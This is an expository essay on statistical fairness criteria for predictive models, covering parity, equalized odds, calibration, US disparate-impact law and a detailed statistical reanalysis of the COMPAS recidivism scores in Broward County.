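Dwork and colleagues raised this kind of objection in 2012, as did Hardt, Price and Srebro in 2016, in the paper that proposed equalized odds. Foulds and Pan, in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, quote both papers at length, although they defend parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro note that the problem can arise without any ill will. If one group has few members in the training data, a model may learn little about them and pick among them almost at random. Dwork and colleagues describe a deliberate version, the "self-fulfilling prophecy", in which someone selects unqualified members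 of a group on purpose, waits for them to fail, and cites the failures as a reason to stop selecting from that group. The college's records could be used this way, because they would show that 90% of the people with offers in group 0 finished and only 50% of those in group 1, although the two groups of applicants were equally able.

*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2021) gives the extreme case. Half of each group has a positive label, and a model is always right about one group and always wrong about the other. The model selects half of each group, so its parity gap is zero.

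Parity between large groups can also hide disparities within them. In an example that Foulds and Pan quote, a classifier gives the positive prediction only to Black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, the selection rate is 50% for men, women, Black people and white people, but zero for Black women. Equalized odds doesn't prevent this if outcomes are spread evenly over the four combinations, because the error rates then also match by race and by sex.

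Foulds and Pan answer that developers can avoid building such a model. They argue that no single number can detect every kind of bad behaviour, so an analyst should look at what the model does and add finer groups or further constraints where needed. This seems right for developers. The lottery shows that parity is not sufficient for fairness, but a developer who also checks accuracy in each group would notice that it is 90% in one and 50% in the other. The reply is less helpful to an auditor who has only the selection rates, and it does not justify treating a gap of zero as proof of fairness.

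Parity also doesn't restrict how a model equalizes selection rates. A court that flags 60% of one group as dangerous and 30% of another can close the gap by flagging 60% of both. Foulds and Pan describe a satirical paper in which an algorithm selects old people to be ground into food and picks too many white men. The designers make it "fair" by having it pick more people from other groups.

### Correct predictions that parity rules out

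Yeom and Tschantz mention predicting physical strength as a task where parity between men and women could make a model useless. Suppose, in an invented example, that a removal firm needs people who can carry 50 kilograms upstairs, and that 60 of 100 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants can. The firm has all the applicants try, and so identifies exactly those 80 people. If it had to fill 80 jobs under parity, it would hire 40 men and 40 women. It would turn away 20 men who can do the work and hire 20 women who can't. These 40 mistakes are the fewest that the lower bound on the joint error allows.

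In *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making*, Morgan and Pass (2019) apply the same reasoning to COMPAS. They argue that if one group's members are rearrested more often, one would reasonably expect a classifier to give that group higher scores on average, so parity "may not make sense". Hardt went further in a blog post that Foulds and Pan quote, calling any paper that adopts demographic parity as a general measure of fairness "fundamentally flawed", though he accepted that the measure is not unreasonable for some applications.

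Critics of parity often prefer equalized odds, but Morgan and Pass show that it can give a human decision-maker a reason to discriminate. Suppose the base rates are 50% in group 0 and 30% in group 1, and a model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. A flagged person then has an 80% chance of rearrest in group 0 and a 63% chance in group 1. A judge who knows each person's group and wants to detain anyone with a risk above 70% does best by acting on flags in group 0 and ignoring them in group 1. Morgan and Pass prove that, with two outcome classes and apart from small tolerances, a classifier with equalized odds can avoid creating such a reason only if base rates are equal or the available facts separate the two classes perfectly.

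The removal firm is a persuasive example partly because its label has no flaws, which is rare. Carrying the weight is the job itself, and the firm watches everyone do it.

### Hedden's coins

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Brian Hedden tries to show that unequal selection rates can be harmless even when base rates are equal. In his example, everyone receives a coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into room A or room B. The predictor uses the chance on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5, regardless of room.

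Hedden supposes that room A ends up with 12 people whose coins have a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 whose coins have a 0.125 chance. In room B, the chance is 0.6 for 10 people and 0.4 for the other 10. The example keeps the arithmetic simple by having the coins land heads exactly in proportion to these chances, so 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
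| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Heads among those predicted heads | 75% | 60% |
| Tails among those predicted tails | 88% | 60% |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |

The predictor fails ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden lists, including demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. It satisfies only calibration within groups, in the strict form where 60% of the people in each group who score 0.6 must have the predicted outcome. Yet Hedden thinks it is obviously fair to the people in both rooms, and no other predictor could be expected to do as well. He concludes that none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness.

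The rates differ because room A is full of clear cases and room B is full of close calls. Writers on discrimination call this the problem of infra-marginality. A fair rule treats people at the cut-off alike, but selection rates and error rates are averages over everyone, including people far from the cut-off.

The arithmetic is correct, and the example holds up under some further tests. Forcing parity on it would benefit no one. The way that adds the fewest expected errors is to predict heads for two of the ten people in room B with 0.4 coins. This raises the expected number of errors only from 12 to 12.4, but those two people then receive a different prediction from the eight others with identical coins. Moving the cut-off doesn't help either. The selection rates are 60% and zero at a cut-off of 0.7, and 60% and 100% at 0.3, so the gap grows in both cases and reverses at 0.3, although the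 scores stay the same. A single cut-off achieves parity only by selecting everyone or no one.

The example depends more on the lottery that assigns people to rooms than it first appears to. Hedden defines the criteria by expected rates, so that luck cannot make a predictor fair or unfair. But he takes the expectation over the coin flips, after people have entered their rooms. Before that, everyone is equally likely to land in either room, and the expected selection rate is 55% in both. With only 20 people in each room, the gap would be at least 10 points in about three quarters of all random assignments of these 40 people. A defender of parity can therefore say that the gap in the example is accidental and would almost certainly shrink towards zero in large rooms. A gap that persists among thousands of people, between groups that were not formed by lottery, needs some other explanation.

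Hedden grants that race, unlike a room, has a history of oppression and influences people's behavior and features, and that real groups with equal base rates probably have similar spreads of risk. This doesn't affect his argument, because one fair predictor that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness does not require it. He also allows that a violation may be evidence of unfairness. He considers the objection that predictions without consequences can't be unfair to anyone, and replies that one could attach payoffs to the predictions and still find no one treated differently because of their room.

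Calibration survives Hedden's coin example partly because he stipulates that the numbers on the coins are true. Yeom and Tschantz show that calibrated scores can still lead to very unequal decisions. In their example, scaled here to 100 people per group, 50 people in each group have a positive label. The model gives everyone in group 0 a score of 50%. In group 1, it gives two people with negative labels a score of zero and the other 98 a score of 51%. Both sets of scores are calibrated (50 of those 98 people, or about 51%, have a positive label). A cut-off between 50% and 51% selects 98 people from group 1 and nobody from group 0. The example counts against relying on calibration alone, which is consistent with Hedden's view that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness.

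Hedden also describes a case where calibration requires treating groups differently. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that the coins in room A have a 0.1 chance of heads and the coins in room B have a 0.3 chance. The only calibrated scores are 0.1 for everyone in A and 0.3 for everyone in B, so the predictor must use the room. If he had to choose between calibration and the rule against using group membership, Hedden would give up the rule. Many people who accept that for rooms would hesitate to accept it for race.

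Foulds and Pan object that arguments from infra-marginality assume that a person's risk score captures what he or she deserves and that risk differs between groups for legitimate reasons. Both assumptions are true of the coins by design but open to dispute when the groups are races and the score predicts arrest.

### Faulty labels and unjust differences

The case for parity combines the complaint that the label is inaccurate with the complaint that the facts themselves result from injustice. These complaints support parity in different ways.

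A medical school provides a clear case of a bad label. Foulds and Pan describe how St George's developed a program in the late 1970s and early 1980s for the initial screening of applicants. The developers adjusted it until its scores correlated more than 90% with those of the human selection panel. The panel had been marking down women and members of racial minorities, so the program did too. The model was excellent when judged by its label, the panel's scores. Bringing its selection rates closer together would have made it less accurate at predicting those scores, but might well have made it more accurate at predicting who would make a good doctor.

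An example of unfairness in the facts themselves comes from a 1965 speech by President Lyndon Johnson, which Foulds and Pan quote in another writer's paraphrase. Two people run a hundred-yard race, one with his legs shackled. The judges stop the race when the shackled runner has gone ten yards and the other fifty. Removing the shackles still leaves him forty yards behind. A model that predicts the winner from that point would be right to pick the leader, and a better record of the runners' positions would not change its prediction. Foulds and Pan think university admissions can be like this. Poverty, racism and chronic stress lower some students' grades, so an accurate forecast of grades may not be a fair way to allocate places. They distinguish the statistical task of predicting a label from the economic task of allocating something, and say that an allocation may depart even from a perfect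 prediction.

Hedden prefers to leave the predictor alone and correct the injustice elsewhere. He compares it to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers. A city could exempt them, but it would do better to keep the charge simple and cut their income tax. He admits that correcting the injustice elsewhere may be politically impossible, and that whoever builds the predictor rarely has any power over taxes or sentencing. In some such cases, he thinks, there is good reason to modify even a predictor that is itself fair. He is therefore closer to Foulds and Pan than their conclusions suggest, though he would call the modification a matter of justice in general where they would call it fairness in the model.

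Some prediction tasks have no correct answer that parity could rule out. Foulds and Pan worked on a career-advice system, trained on social media data, that disproportionately recommended computer science and management to boys, and nursing, homemaking and customer service to girls. They reduced the disparity with a parity-based method. A teenager who has not yet chosen a career has no "true" label, so the objection that parity forbids correct predictions has little force here.

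### Two worldviews and the ground between them

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian gave the dispute over labels a formal shape in 2016, and Yeom and Tschantz build on a simplified version of it. They distinguish the label from the construct, which is the fact that really matters for the decision. For a sentencing tool the construct might be whether a defendant commits another crime, and the label whether the police arrest him for one. Since nobody observes the construct directly, anyone who judges a model has to assume something about it. Friedler and colleagues called such assumptions worldviews and described two:

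- "We're all equal" holds that the construct has the same distribution in both groups, so any difference in the recorded base rates is an artefact.
- "What you see is what you get" holds that the label matches the construct.

Yeom and Tschantz then define disparity amplification as a parity gap larger than the real gap between the groups, measured on the construct. If the groups are really equal, any parity gap is amplification and a perfect model has none, so demographic parity is the right test. If the label is accurate and base rates differ, a perfect model's parity gap equals the base-rate gap, so the model fails demographic parity. It satisfies equalized odds, which also prevents amplification, because a model with equalized odds never has a parity gap larger than the base-rate gap.

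Each test gives the wrong result under the other assumption. In the earlier example, 60% of each group reoffended, but unequal policing produced recorded base rates of 50% and 30%. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, measured against those arrest records. It satisfies equalized odds, but it has a parity gap of 12 percentage points even though the two groups reoffended at the same rate.

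Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either worldview is ever exactly true, so they propose a scale between the two. Let α be the share of the recorded base-rate gap that is real. A model passes their test if

parity gap ≤ α × base-rate gap

Suppose that 60% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 reoffend, and that the police catch five sixths of the reoffenders in group 0 and three fifths of those in group 1. The recorded base rates are again 50% and 30%, but now half of the 20-point gap reflects a real difference in reoffending.

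| Assumption | α | Largest gap that passes |
|---|---|---|
| We're all equal | 0 | 0 points |
| Half of the recorded gap is real | 0.5 | 10 points |
| What you see is what you get | 1 | 20 points |

They also work out what happens when a regulator chooses the wrong α. If the true α is 0.5 and the regulator insists on 0, the model's accuracy in predicting real reoffending, averaged over the two groups, cannot exceed 95%. If the regulator allows an α of 1, a model can pass with a gap twice as large as the real one.

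This replaces a dispute over definitions with an empirical question, which is progress, but the question is hard to answer because the training data contain only the label and can't reveal α. Yeom and Tschantz would leave its value to social research and public dialogue. The test also ignores the direction of the gap, so a model that flagged more people in the group with less reoffending could pass. And it does not deal with the shackled runner, whose disadvantage is real (α is 1) and unjust. Yeom and Tschantz suggest that choosing a different construct with the history in mind can sometimes address this problem. For example, one might try to predict what an applicant could achieve with decent schooling, although no one has a label for that.

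### What to do when nobody knows

Foulds and Pan address the common situation where an organisation can't tell whether a disparity is fair. If it removes a fair disparity by mistake, the advantaged group bears the harm. If it leaves an unfair one in place, the disadvantaged group does, and that group usually has fewer resources to absorb it. They conclude that when the disparity is at least as likely to be unfair as fair, enforcing parity does less expected harm. The reasoning extends to other odds. If p is the probability that the disparity is unfair, intervention is better when

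p × harm to the disadvantaged group > (1 − p) × harm to the advantaged group

so if the same setback hurts the disadvantaged group twice as much, any p above one third is enough.

This approach is reasonable for scarce benefits such as college places, but it works less well for predicting crime because the calculation leaves out victims. A mistaken release can harm someone on neither side of the calculation, or someone in the group the policy was meant to protect. Foulds and Pan say there should be good reason to suspect unfairness, no evidence of a legitimate cause, and little loss of accuracy. They look for the smallest disparity that keeps at least 95% of the original model's accuracy, so a model that was right 80% of the time could fall no lower than 76%.

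They accept that parity is the wrong measure when a known third factor explains the gap. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. Men had the higher admission rate overall, although more than half of the departments admitted women at a higher rate, because women had applied more often to selective departments. In a made-up version, one department admits 50% of all applicants and another admits 10%. If 80 of 100 men apply to the first department, 80 of 100 women apply to the second, and everyone else applies to the other one, 42 men and 18 women get in. The overall gap is 24 percentage points, even though each department admits men and women at the same rate.

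### Selection rates in American law

US employment law treats unequal selection rates as a reason to investigate. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that it also covers practices that appear neutral but disadvantage one group more than others, if they are not sufficiently related to the job. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The employer had required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test, and neither was significantly related to job performance.

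The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. If a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard that as evidence of adverse impact. At the removal firm, where 60% of men pass, any rate below 48% would count, and the women's rate is 20%. But that would not make the test unlawful. The Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), describes three steps in a case that reaches trial:

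1. The person complaining shows that a particular employment practice causes the disparity.
2. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

The removal firm has a good answer at the second step, because its test consists of the work itself. The demographic parity formula has no second step, and Yeom and Tschantz write that it "abstracts away" the law's exceptions. Because the law does have a second step, the four-fifths rule is a screening device, and a ratio below 0.8 neither establishes nor defines discrimination. The rule also applies only to employment, so it has no legal force over risk scores in a criminal court.

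The federal government has turned against disparate impact as a whole. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. The Justice Department rescinded parts of its civil rights rules in December 2025 to carry out the order. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department dropped its rule in July 2026 and will treat school policies as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional.

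The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued its opinion on June 9, 2026. It calls the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal results regardless of intent and so push them to decide by race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates did better. Similarly, in the mathematics, the most accurate way to achieve parity is usually to set a separate cut-off for each group. The opinion would keep disparate impact only to expose intentional discrimination. It would presume that selection procedures are job-related and let an employer defend one by showing that it rationally serves a valid business purpose.

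Former leaders of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, dispute this. According to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, they say that decades of Supreme Court decisions have found no conflict between disparate-impact claims and equal protection. They add that the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the commission, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the legal test for any screening device, including an AI system, is still whether it measures what the job requires.

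By late 2026 the Uniform Guidelines were losing official support. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the federal government's personnel office removed them from its rules from July 31, with limited effect on private employers. Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026) reports that the EEOC voted in October to rescind separate guidance from 2012 on screening job applicants with criminal histories. According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected a final rescission of the Uniform Guidelines in November 2026, effective in January 2027, but no final rule had yet appeared, and the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.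 These changes do not repeal the statute, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and neither an executive order nor an agency opinion can remove it.

Selection rates also appeal to lawyers because calculating them requires no record of outcomes. Bargh and colleagues make this point about the Netherlands, where investigators often know whom a system selected but not what they would have found among everyone else. They cite a study of checks on student grants and another on the overrepresentation of minorities in Dutch criminal justice. Both studies used selection rates because they lacked reliable data on outcomes. However, a gap in such a study may reflect unequal treatment, unequal base rates or both.

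### Where each argument holds

The critics' argument is strongest when the label is the outcome that matters, the records are equally good for both groups, and nobody expects the decision to make up for earlier injustice. The removal firm meets the first two conditions, and loan repayment comes fairly close. When all three hold, parity makes people worse off without making the decision fairer. Hedden's coins also show that even equal base rates don't guarantee equal selection rates.

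There is a good case for parity when the groups are actually equal but the records show a difference, as "we're all equal" assumes. If the recorded gap is partly real, the same argument supports reducing the gap in selection rates, but not to zero. If the recorded gap is wholly real but unjust, parity is a way of sharing out benefits, and its defenders have to show that this decision is the right place to do it. The careless-selection objection applies in all three cases, so someone has to check that the model selects well within each group.

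Recidivism prediction is a difficult case for both sides. Arrests are an unreliable record of crime, which supports the argument for parity. But a positive prediction burdens the person it is made about, and much of the harm comes from errors, such as detaining people who would not have reoffended. Foulds and Pan themselves recommend equalized odds when errors cause the harm, and parity when the disparity in the labels is substantially unfair. For a tool like COMPAS, these recommendations can conflict.

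## Audits of COMPAS scores in Broward County

The COMPAS risk score fails both demographic parity and equalized odds in Broward County. It labeled 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants as likely to reoffend, a gap of 24 percentage points, although the shares rearrested within two years differed by only 12 points. The people who first argued over the score paid little attention to this gap and disagreed instead about whether the score's errors fell mainly on Black defendants and whether a given score indicated the same risk for both groups.

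### The score and the arrest records

Pretrial staff in Broward County go through the COMPAS questionnaire with defendants soon after arrest. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that about 69% of defendants answered it on the day they went to jail or the day after. The formula for the risk score is secret, but according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the questionnaire's 137 items record a person's needs and are not used in the score.

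COMPAS gives each defendant separate scores for the risk of any new offence, of a violent offence and of failing to appear in court. Each score is a decile from 1 to 10 that ranks the defendant against a reference group, not a probability. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

The sheriff's office gave ProPublica the scores of 18,610 people, and the reporters kept the 11,757 whom staff had assessed before trial. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. To find the case that had led to each assessment, they looked for an arrest or charge within 30 days of it. They counted a defendant as a recidivist if the defendant then committed a new offence that led to a jail booking. Traffic tickets, arrests for missing a court date and later charges for older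 crimes did not count. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% had the wrong records attached.

The reporters set their cut-off at 5 because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. Their main comparison uses two-year recidivism as the label and covers 7,214 people with two years of follow-up, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

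| Kind of case | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| True negative: low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive: score of 5 or more, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| False negative: low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| True positive: score of 5 or more, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |

These counts give the following rates.

| Rate | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
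| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Selection rate | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| New arrests among those with a score of 5 or more | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| New arrests among those with a low score | 35.0% | 28.8% |
| Correct predictions | 63.8% | 67.0% |

### A gap twice as large as a perfect predictor's

The demographic parity gap is 24 points and the parity ratio is 0.59. A perfect predictor would have a gap of 12 points, the difference in base rates. Chance explains little of the excess, since the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 22 to 26 points. ProPublica mistakenly kept about 1,000 people with new arrests in the file, but Barenstein's corrected counts give almost the same gap, 24.7 points.

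The gap in selection rates between Black and white defendants is 12 points larger than the gap in their base rates because COMPAS's errors skewed in opposite directions for the two groups. Among Black defendants, COMPAS made 273 more false positives than false negatives, which put their selection rate 7.4 points above their base rate. Among white defendants, it made 112 fewer false positives than false negatives, which put their selection rate 4.6 points below their base rate.

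The selection-rate identity shows how much of the gap the base rates could produce alone:

selection rate = FPR + base rate × (TPR − FPR)

The share of defendants flagged is 0.448 + 0.514 × (0.720 − 0.448) = 0.588 for Black defendants and 0.235 + 0.394 × (0.523 − 0.235) = 0.348 for white defendants, a parity gap of 24 points. Among all 7,214 defendants, the true positive rate is 63% and the false positive rate is 32%. If both groups had those error rates, the parity gap would be the 12-point base-rate gap multiplied by 0.30 (the difference between the two rates before rounding), or a little under 4 points. The other 20 points come from the difference in error rates between the groups. Applying either group's error rates to both groups also gives a gap of between 3 and 4 points.

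With a calibrated tool, the same 12-point gap in base rates produces a much larger parity gap. Across all defendants, 61% of those who scored 5 or more had a new arrest, compared with 31% of those who scored lower. If both groups had exactly these outcome rates, the parity gap would be the base-rate gap divided by 0.30 (the difference between the two rates), or 40 points. The COMPAS gap lies between this and the 4 points expected if both groups had equal error rates.

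The error rates differ mainly because the two groups' scores are distributed differently. ProPublica's charts show Black defendants spread evenly from 1 to 10 and white defendants concentrated at the low end. When the same cut-off of 5 applies to both groups, the group with more high scores is flagged at a higher rate, both among people who go on to reoffend and among people who don't. The earlier example with evenly spread probabilities shows the same effect.

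COMPAS's joint error is 69 points, while the minimum under exact parity in Zhao and Gordon's theorem is only 12. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a tool with a smaller gap and fewer errors than COMPAS. Empirical work would have to establish whether anyone can build one from the information available about defendants.

### ProPublica's charge

ProPublica called COMPAS biased because, among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants had a score of 5 or more, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among defendants who did have a new arrest, COMPAS had rated 48% of white defendants low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

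The reporters also tried to rule out other explanations with a logistic regression, a model of how the odds of a higher score vary with several characteristics at once. It covered 6,172 defendants and held constant their age, sex, number of prior offences, type of charge and later rearrest. The model's much-quoted result is that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, but this figure applies only to men aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no new arrest. Based on the published coefficients, such a man had an 18% chance of a score of 5 or more if he was white and a 26% chance if he was Black. The relative difference is smaller for people who were likely to get a high score anyway.

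Age mattered more than race in this model. Defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely to get a higher score as middle-aged ones. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) raises a related doubt about recidivism models in general, using the Broward data to examine whether they predict rearrest any better than they predict being under 25.

### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe argued in a response paper that a prediction of reoffending was about equally reliable for Black and white defendants, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with higher scores were arrested again. Overall accuracy was also similar. ProPublica quotes the company as describing the unequal error rates as "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups with different score distributions.

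The figures roughly support Northpointe on predictive parity. Higher scores were followed by an arrest 4 points less often for white defendants (95% confidence interval about zero to 8), a difference slightly unfavourable to them. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the same cut-off and also finds a lower predictive value for white defendants than for all races combined.

The defence is weaker for low scores. Among low-scoring defendants, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants were arrested again, a difference too large to attribute to chance. One likely reason is that "low" covers scores from 1 to 4, and Black defendants in that range probably had more 3s and 4s.

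In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica compared each group's selection rate with its base rate. COMPAS had flagged more Black defendants than were later rearrested, but fewer white defendants than were later rearrested. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told the reporters that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

Each perspective has its own denominator, and even ProPublica, which built the tables, once confused the two. It described 45% and 23% as shares of the defendants with higher scores, but they are shares of the defendants with no new arrest. Among those with higher scores, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest.

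ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* makes a similar mistake with likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio, which is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, is 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. The paper concludes from this that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with a higher score. But the ratio measures only how much a higher score raises the odds of reoffending, and the starting odds are 1.06 to 1 for Black defendants and 0.65 to 1 for white defendants. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratios gives odds of 1.70 and 1.45, which correspond to the reoffending rates of 63% and 59% in the tables.

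### The criminologists' reanalysis

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, who had no stake in defending Northpointe's product, also rejected the charge of bias in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They write that they are not advocating for COMPAS or endorsing risk assessment at sentencing. They feared that a faulty story would discourage the use of risk scores, which they thought could help reduce imprisonment.

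"False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses" takes its definition of bias from educational and psychological testing, where a test is biased if the same score predicts different outcomes for different groups. A difference in average scores is not enough to show bias. The paper applies this definition to a smaller file of 5,278 Black and white defendants, again with two-year recidivism as the label.

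| COMPAS category | New arrests, Black defendants | New arrests, white defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1–4) | 35% | 29% |
| Medium (5–7) | 56% | 53% |
| High (8–10) | 75% | 73% |

They also fitted regressions to predict rearrest. With only age and sex held constant, Black defendants had 45% higher odds of a new arrest than white defendants. After they added the COMPAS score to the model, the difference fell to 9% and was no longer statistically significant. The score also ranked people about equally well in each group. A randomly chosen defendant with a new arrest had a higher score than one without about 70% of the time among Black defendants and 69% among white defendants, with ties counted as half.

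This is good evidence that a given score corresponded to roughly the same likelihood of arrest for both groups. It does not resolve ProPublica's complaint about unequal error rates, which also appear in Flores and colleagues' own tables. With a cut-off of 5, the false positive rate was 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants.

They object that the reporters should also have tried the stricter cut-off, which counts only scores of 8 to 10 as positive. ProPublica had reported that version, with false positive rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. In the smaller file, the rates are 14% and 5%. Both are lower than under the original cut-off, but the Black rate rises from about twice the white rate to almost three times. Similarly, the parity gap in selection rates falls from 24 points to 16, while the parity ratio worsens from 0.57 to 0.40.

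A strict cut-off also misses 62% of the Black defendants who reoffend and 80% of the white defendants who do. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that a false negative costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false positive in settings where people use such tools. Those estimates make the strict cut-off hard to defend.

Some of Flores and colleagues' other criticisms are stronger. ProPublica based its conclusion that the score worked differently across races partly on an interaction with a p-value of 0.058, in a sample of more than 10,000. Flores and colleagues rightly call that weak evidence. They also point out that Northpointe developed the recidivism scales for people on probation or similar supervision, while the Broward defendants were awaiting trial. This limits what the data show about COMPAS in its intended setting, but it does less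 to defend Broward County's use of the tool before trial.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova explained the disagreement with an identity that follows from the confusion matrix. Let p be the base rate, FNR the false negative rate and PPV the positive predictive value, the share of positive predictions that are correct.

The number of true positives is the number of people who reoffend multiplied by (1 − FNR). For each true positive there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives, because PPV and 1 − PPV are the shares of right and wrong predictions among the people with higher scores. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing by the number of people who don't reoffend turns that count into the false positive rate, and since reoffenders and non-reoffenders are in the ratio p to 1 − p,

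FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate in the 7,214-person file is 1.06 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.23 for white defendants.

If a tool has the same PPV and FNR in both groups, the last two factors are equal, so any difference in base rates must appear in the false positive rate. With Broward's base rates, the Black false positive rate would be about 1.6 times the white rate (1.06 / 0.65). The two rates could be equal only if the tool's positive predictions were never wrong or it never identified a reoffender. Northpointe therefore could not have satisfied ProPublica by adjusting an imperfect score while keeping predictive parity.

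The identity does not determine which group has more of each type of error. The table compares COMPAS with three hypothetical tools that have a PPV of 61% in both groups. Each pair lists the rate for Black defendants first.

| Tool | False positive rate | False negative rate | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 45% / 23% | 28% / 48% | 59% / 35% |
| Equal false negative rates | 42% / 26% | 37% / 37% | 52% / 40% |
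| Equal false positive rates | 32% / 32% | 52% / 21% | 41% / 51% |
| Equal selection rates | 39% / 31% | 41% / 23% | 49% / 49% |

Predictive parity can therefore hold with a large parity gap, a reversed gap or no gap. But all three imaginary tools separate white reoffenders from other white defendants much better than COMPAS does at this cut-off, and probably no other cut-off on the existing score would produce the same results. The identity explains why *some* imbalance was inevitable, but the size and direction of the actual imbalance also depend on the score's limited accuracy.

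*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that both sides of the dispute were right, which is true of the rates each side reported. That doesn't settle whether COMPAS was fair, because a disparity that follows from arithmetic can still harm people. Chouldechova illustrates this with a hypothetical rule that gives everyone above the cut-off a heavier penalty. Among people who don't reoffend, the average penalty then differs between the groups by the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a score above the cut-off added 30 days in jail, Black defendants who did not reoffend would spend about 6.4 days longer there on average than white defendants who did not reoffend.

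### Demographic parity in the dispute

None of the main parties asked for equal selection rates. ProPublica objected to unequal error rates, while Northpointe and Flores et al. defended the score's predictive value. Chouldechova defines statistical parity but sets it aside as "a difficult criterion to motivate in the recidivism prediction setting". ProPublica came closest when it compared the share of one group that was flagged (59%) with the share that was rearrested (51%), but these are a selection rate and a base rate for the same group.

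Under the same hypothetical 30-day rule, the parity gap determines the difference in average jail time between *all* Black and all white defendants, which would be 7.2 days. That difference would matter to someone concerned with the total burden on each group, even if a prediction of reoffending was equally reliable for both.

Later audits have calculated the demographic parity gap. In *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems*, Yuan and Wang (2024) tested COMPAS against a list of fairness measures on the 7,214-person file. They found a gap of 26 points between Black defendants and all others, including Hispanic and Asian defendants. The gap was 25 points among people with prior offences, so whether defendants had a criminal record explains little of it. The number of prior offences might explain more.

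In their results, the tool fails demographic parity but passes a version of the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 1.81 against a minimum of 0.8. Yuan and Wang point out that this ratio is misleading because a prediction of reoffending is bad for the person. If low scores are counted as the favourable outcome, 41% of Black defendants and 68% of the others get one, and the ratio is 0.61, which clearly fails the rule.

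The auditors conclude from the failed parity test that the predictions were unfair to Black defendants. A parity gap alone does not support that conclusion. They also took their limit of 20 percentage points from the four-fifths rule, which applies to the ratio of two rates, not the difference between them.

### The violent-recidivism score

ProPublica ran the same comparison for the separate violence score, using violent recidivism as the label. Of the 6,454 people in this file, 736 (11%) had a new violent offence on record within two years.

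| Rate | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 13.9% | 9.1% |
| Selection rate | 41.4% | 20.2% |
| False positive rate | 38.1% | 18.5% |
| False negative rate | 38.4% | 62.6% |
| Violent offences among those with a score of 5 or more | 20.7% | 16.8% |

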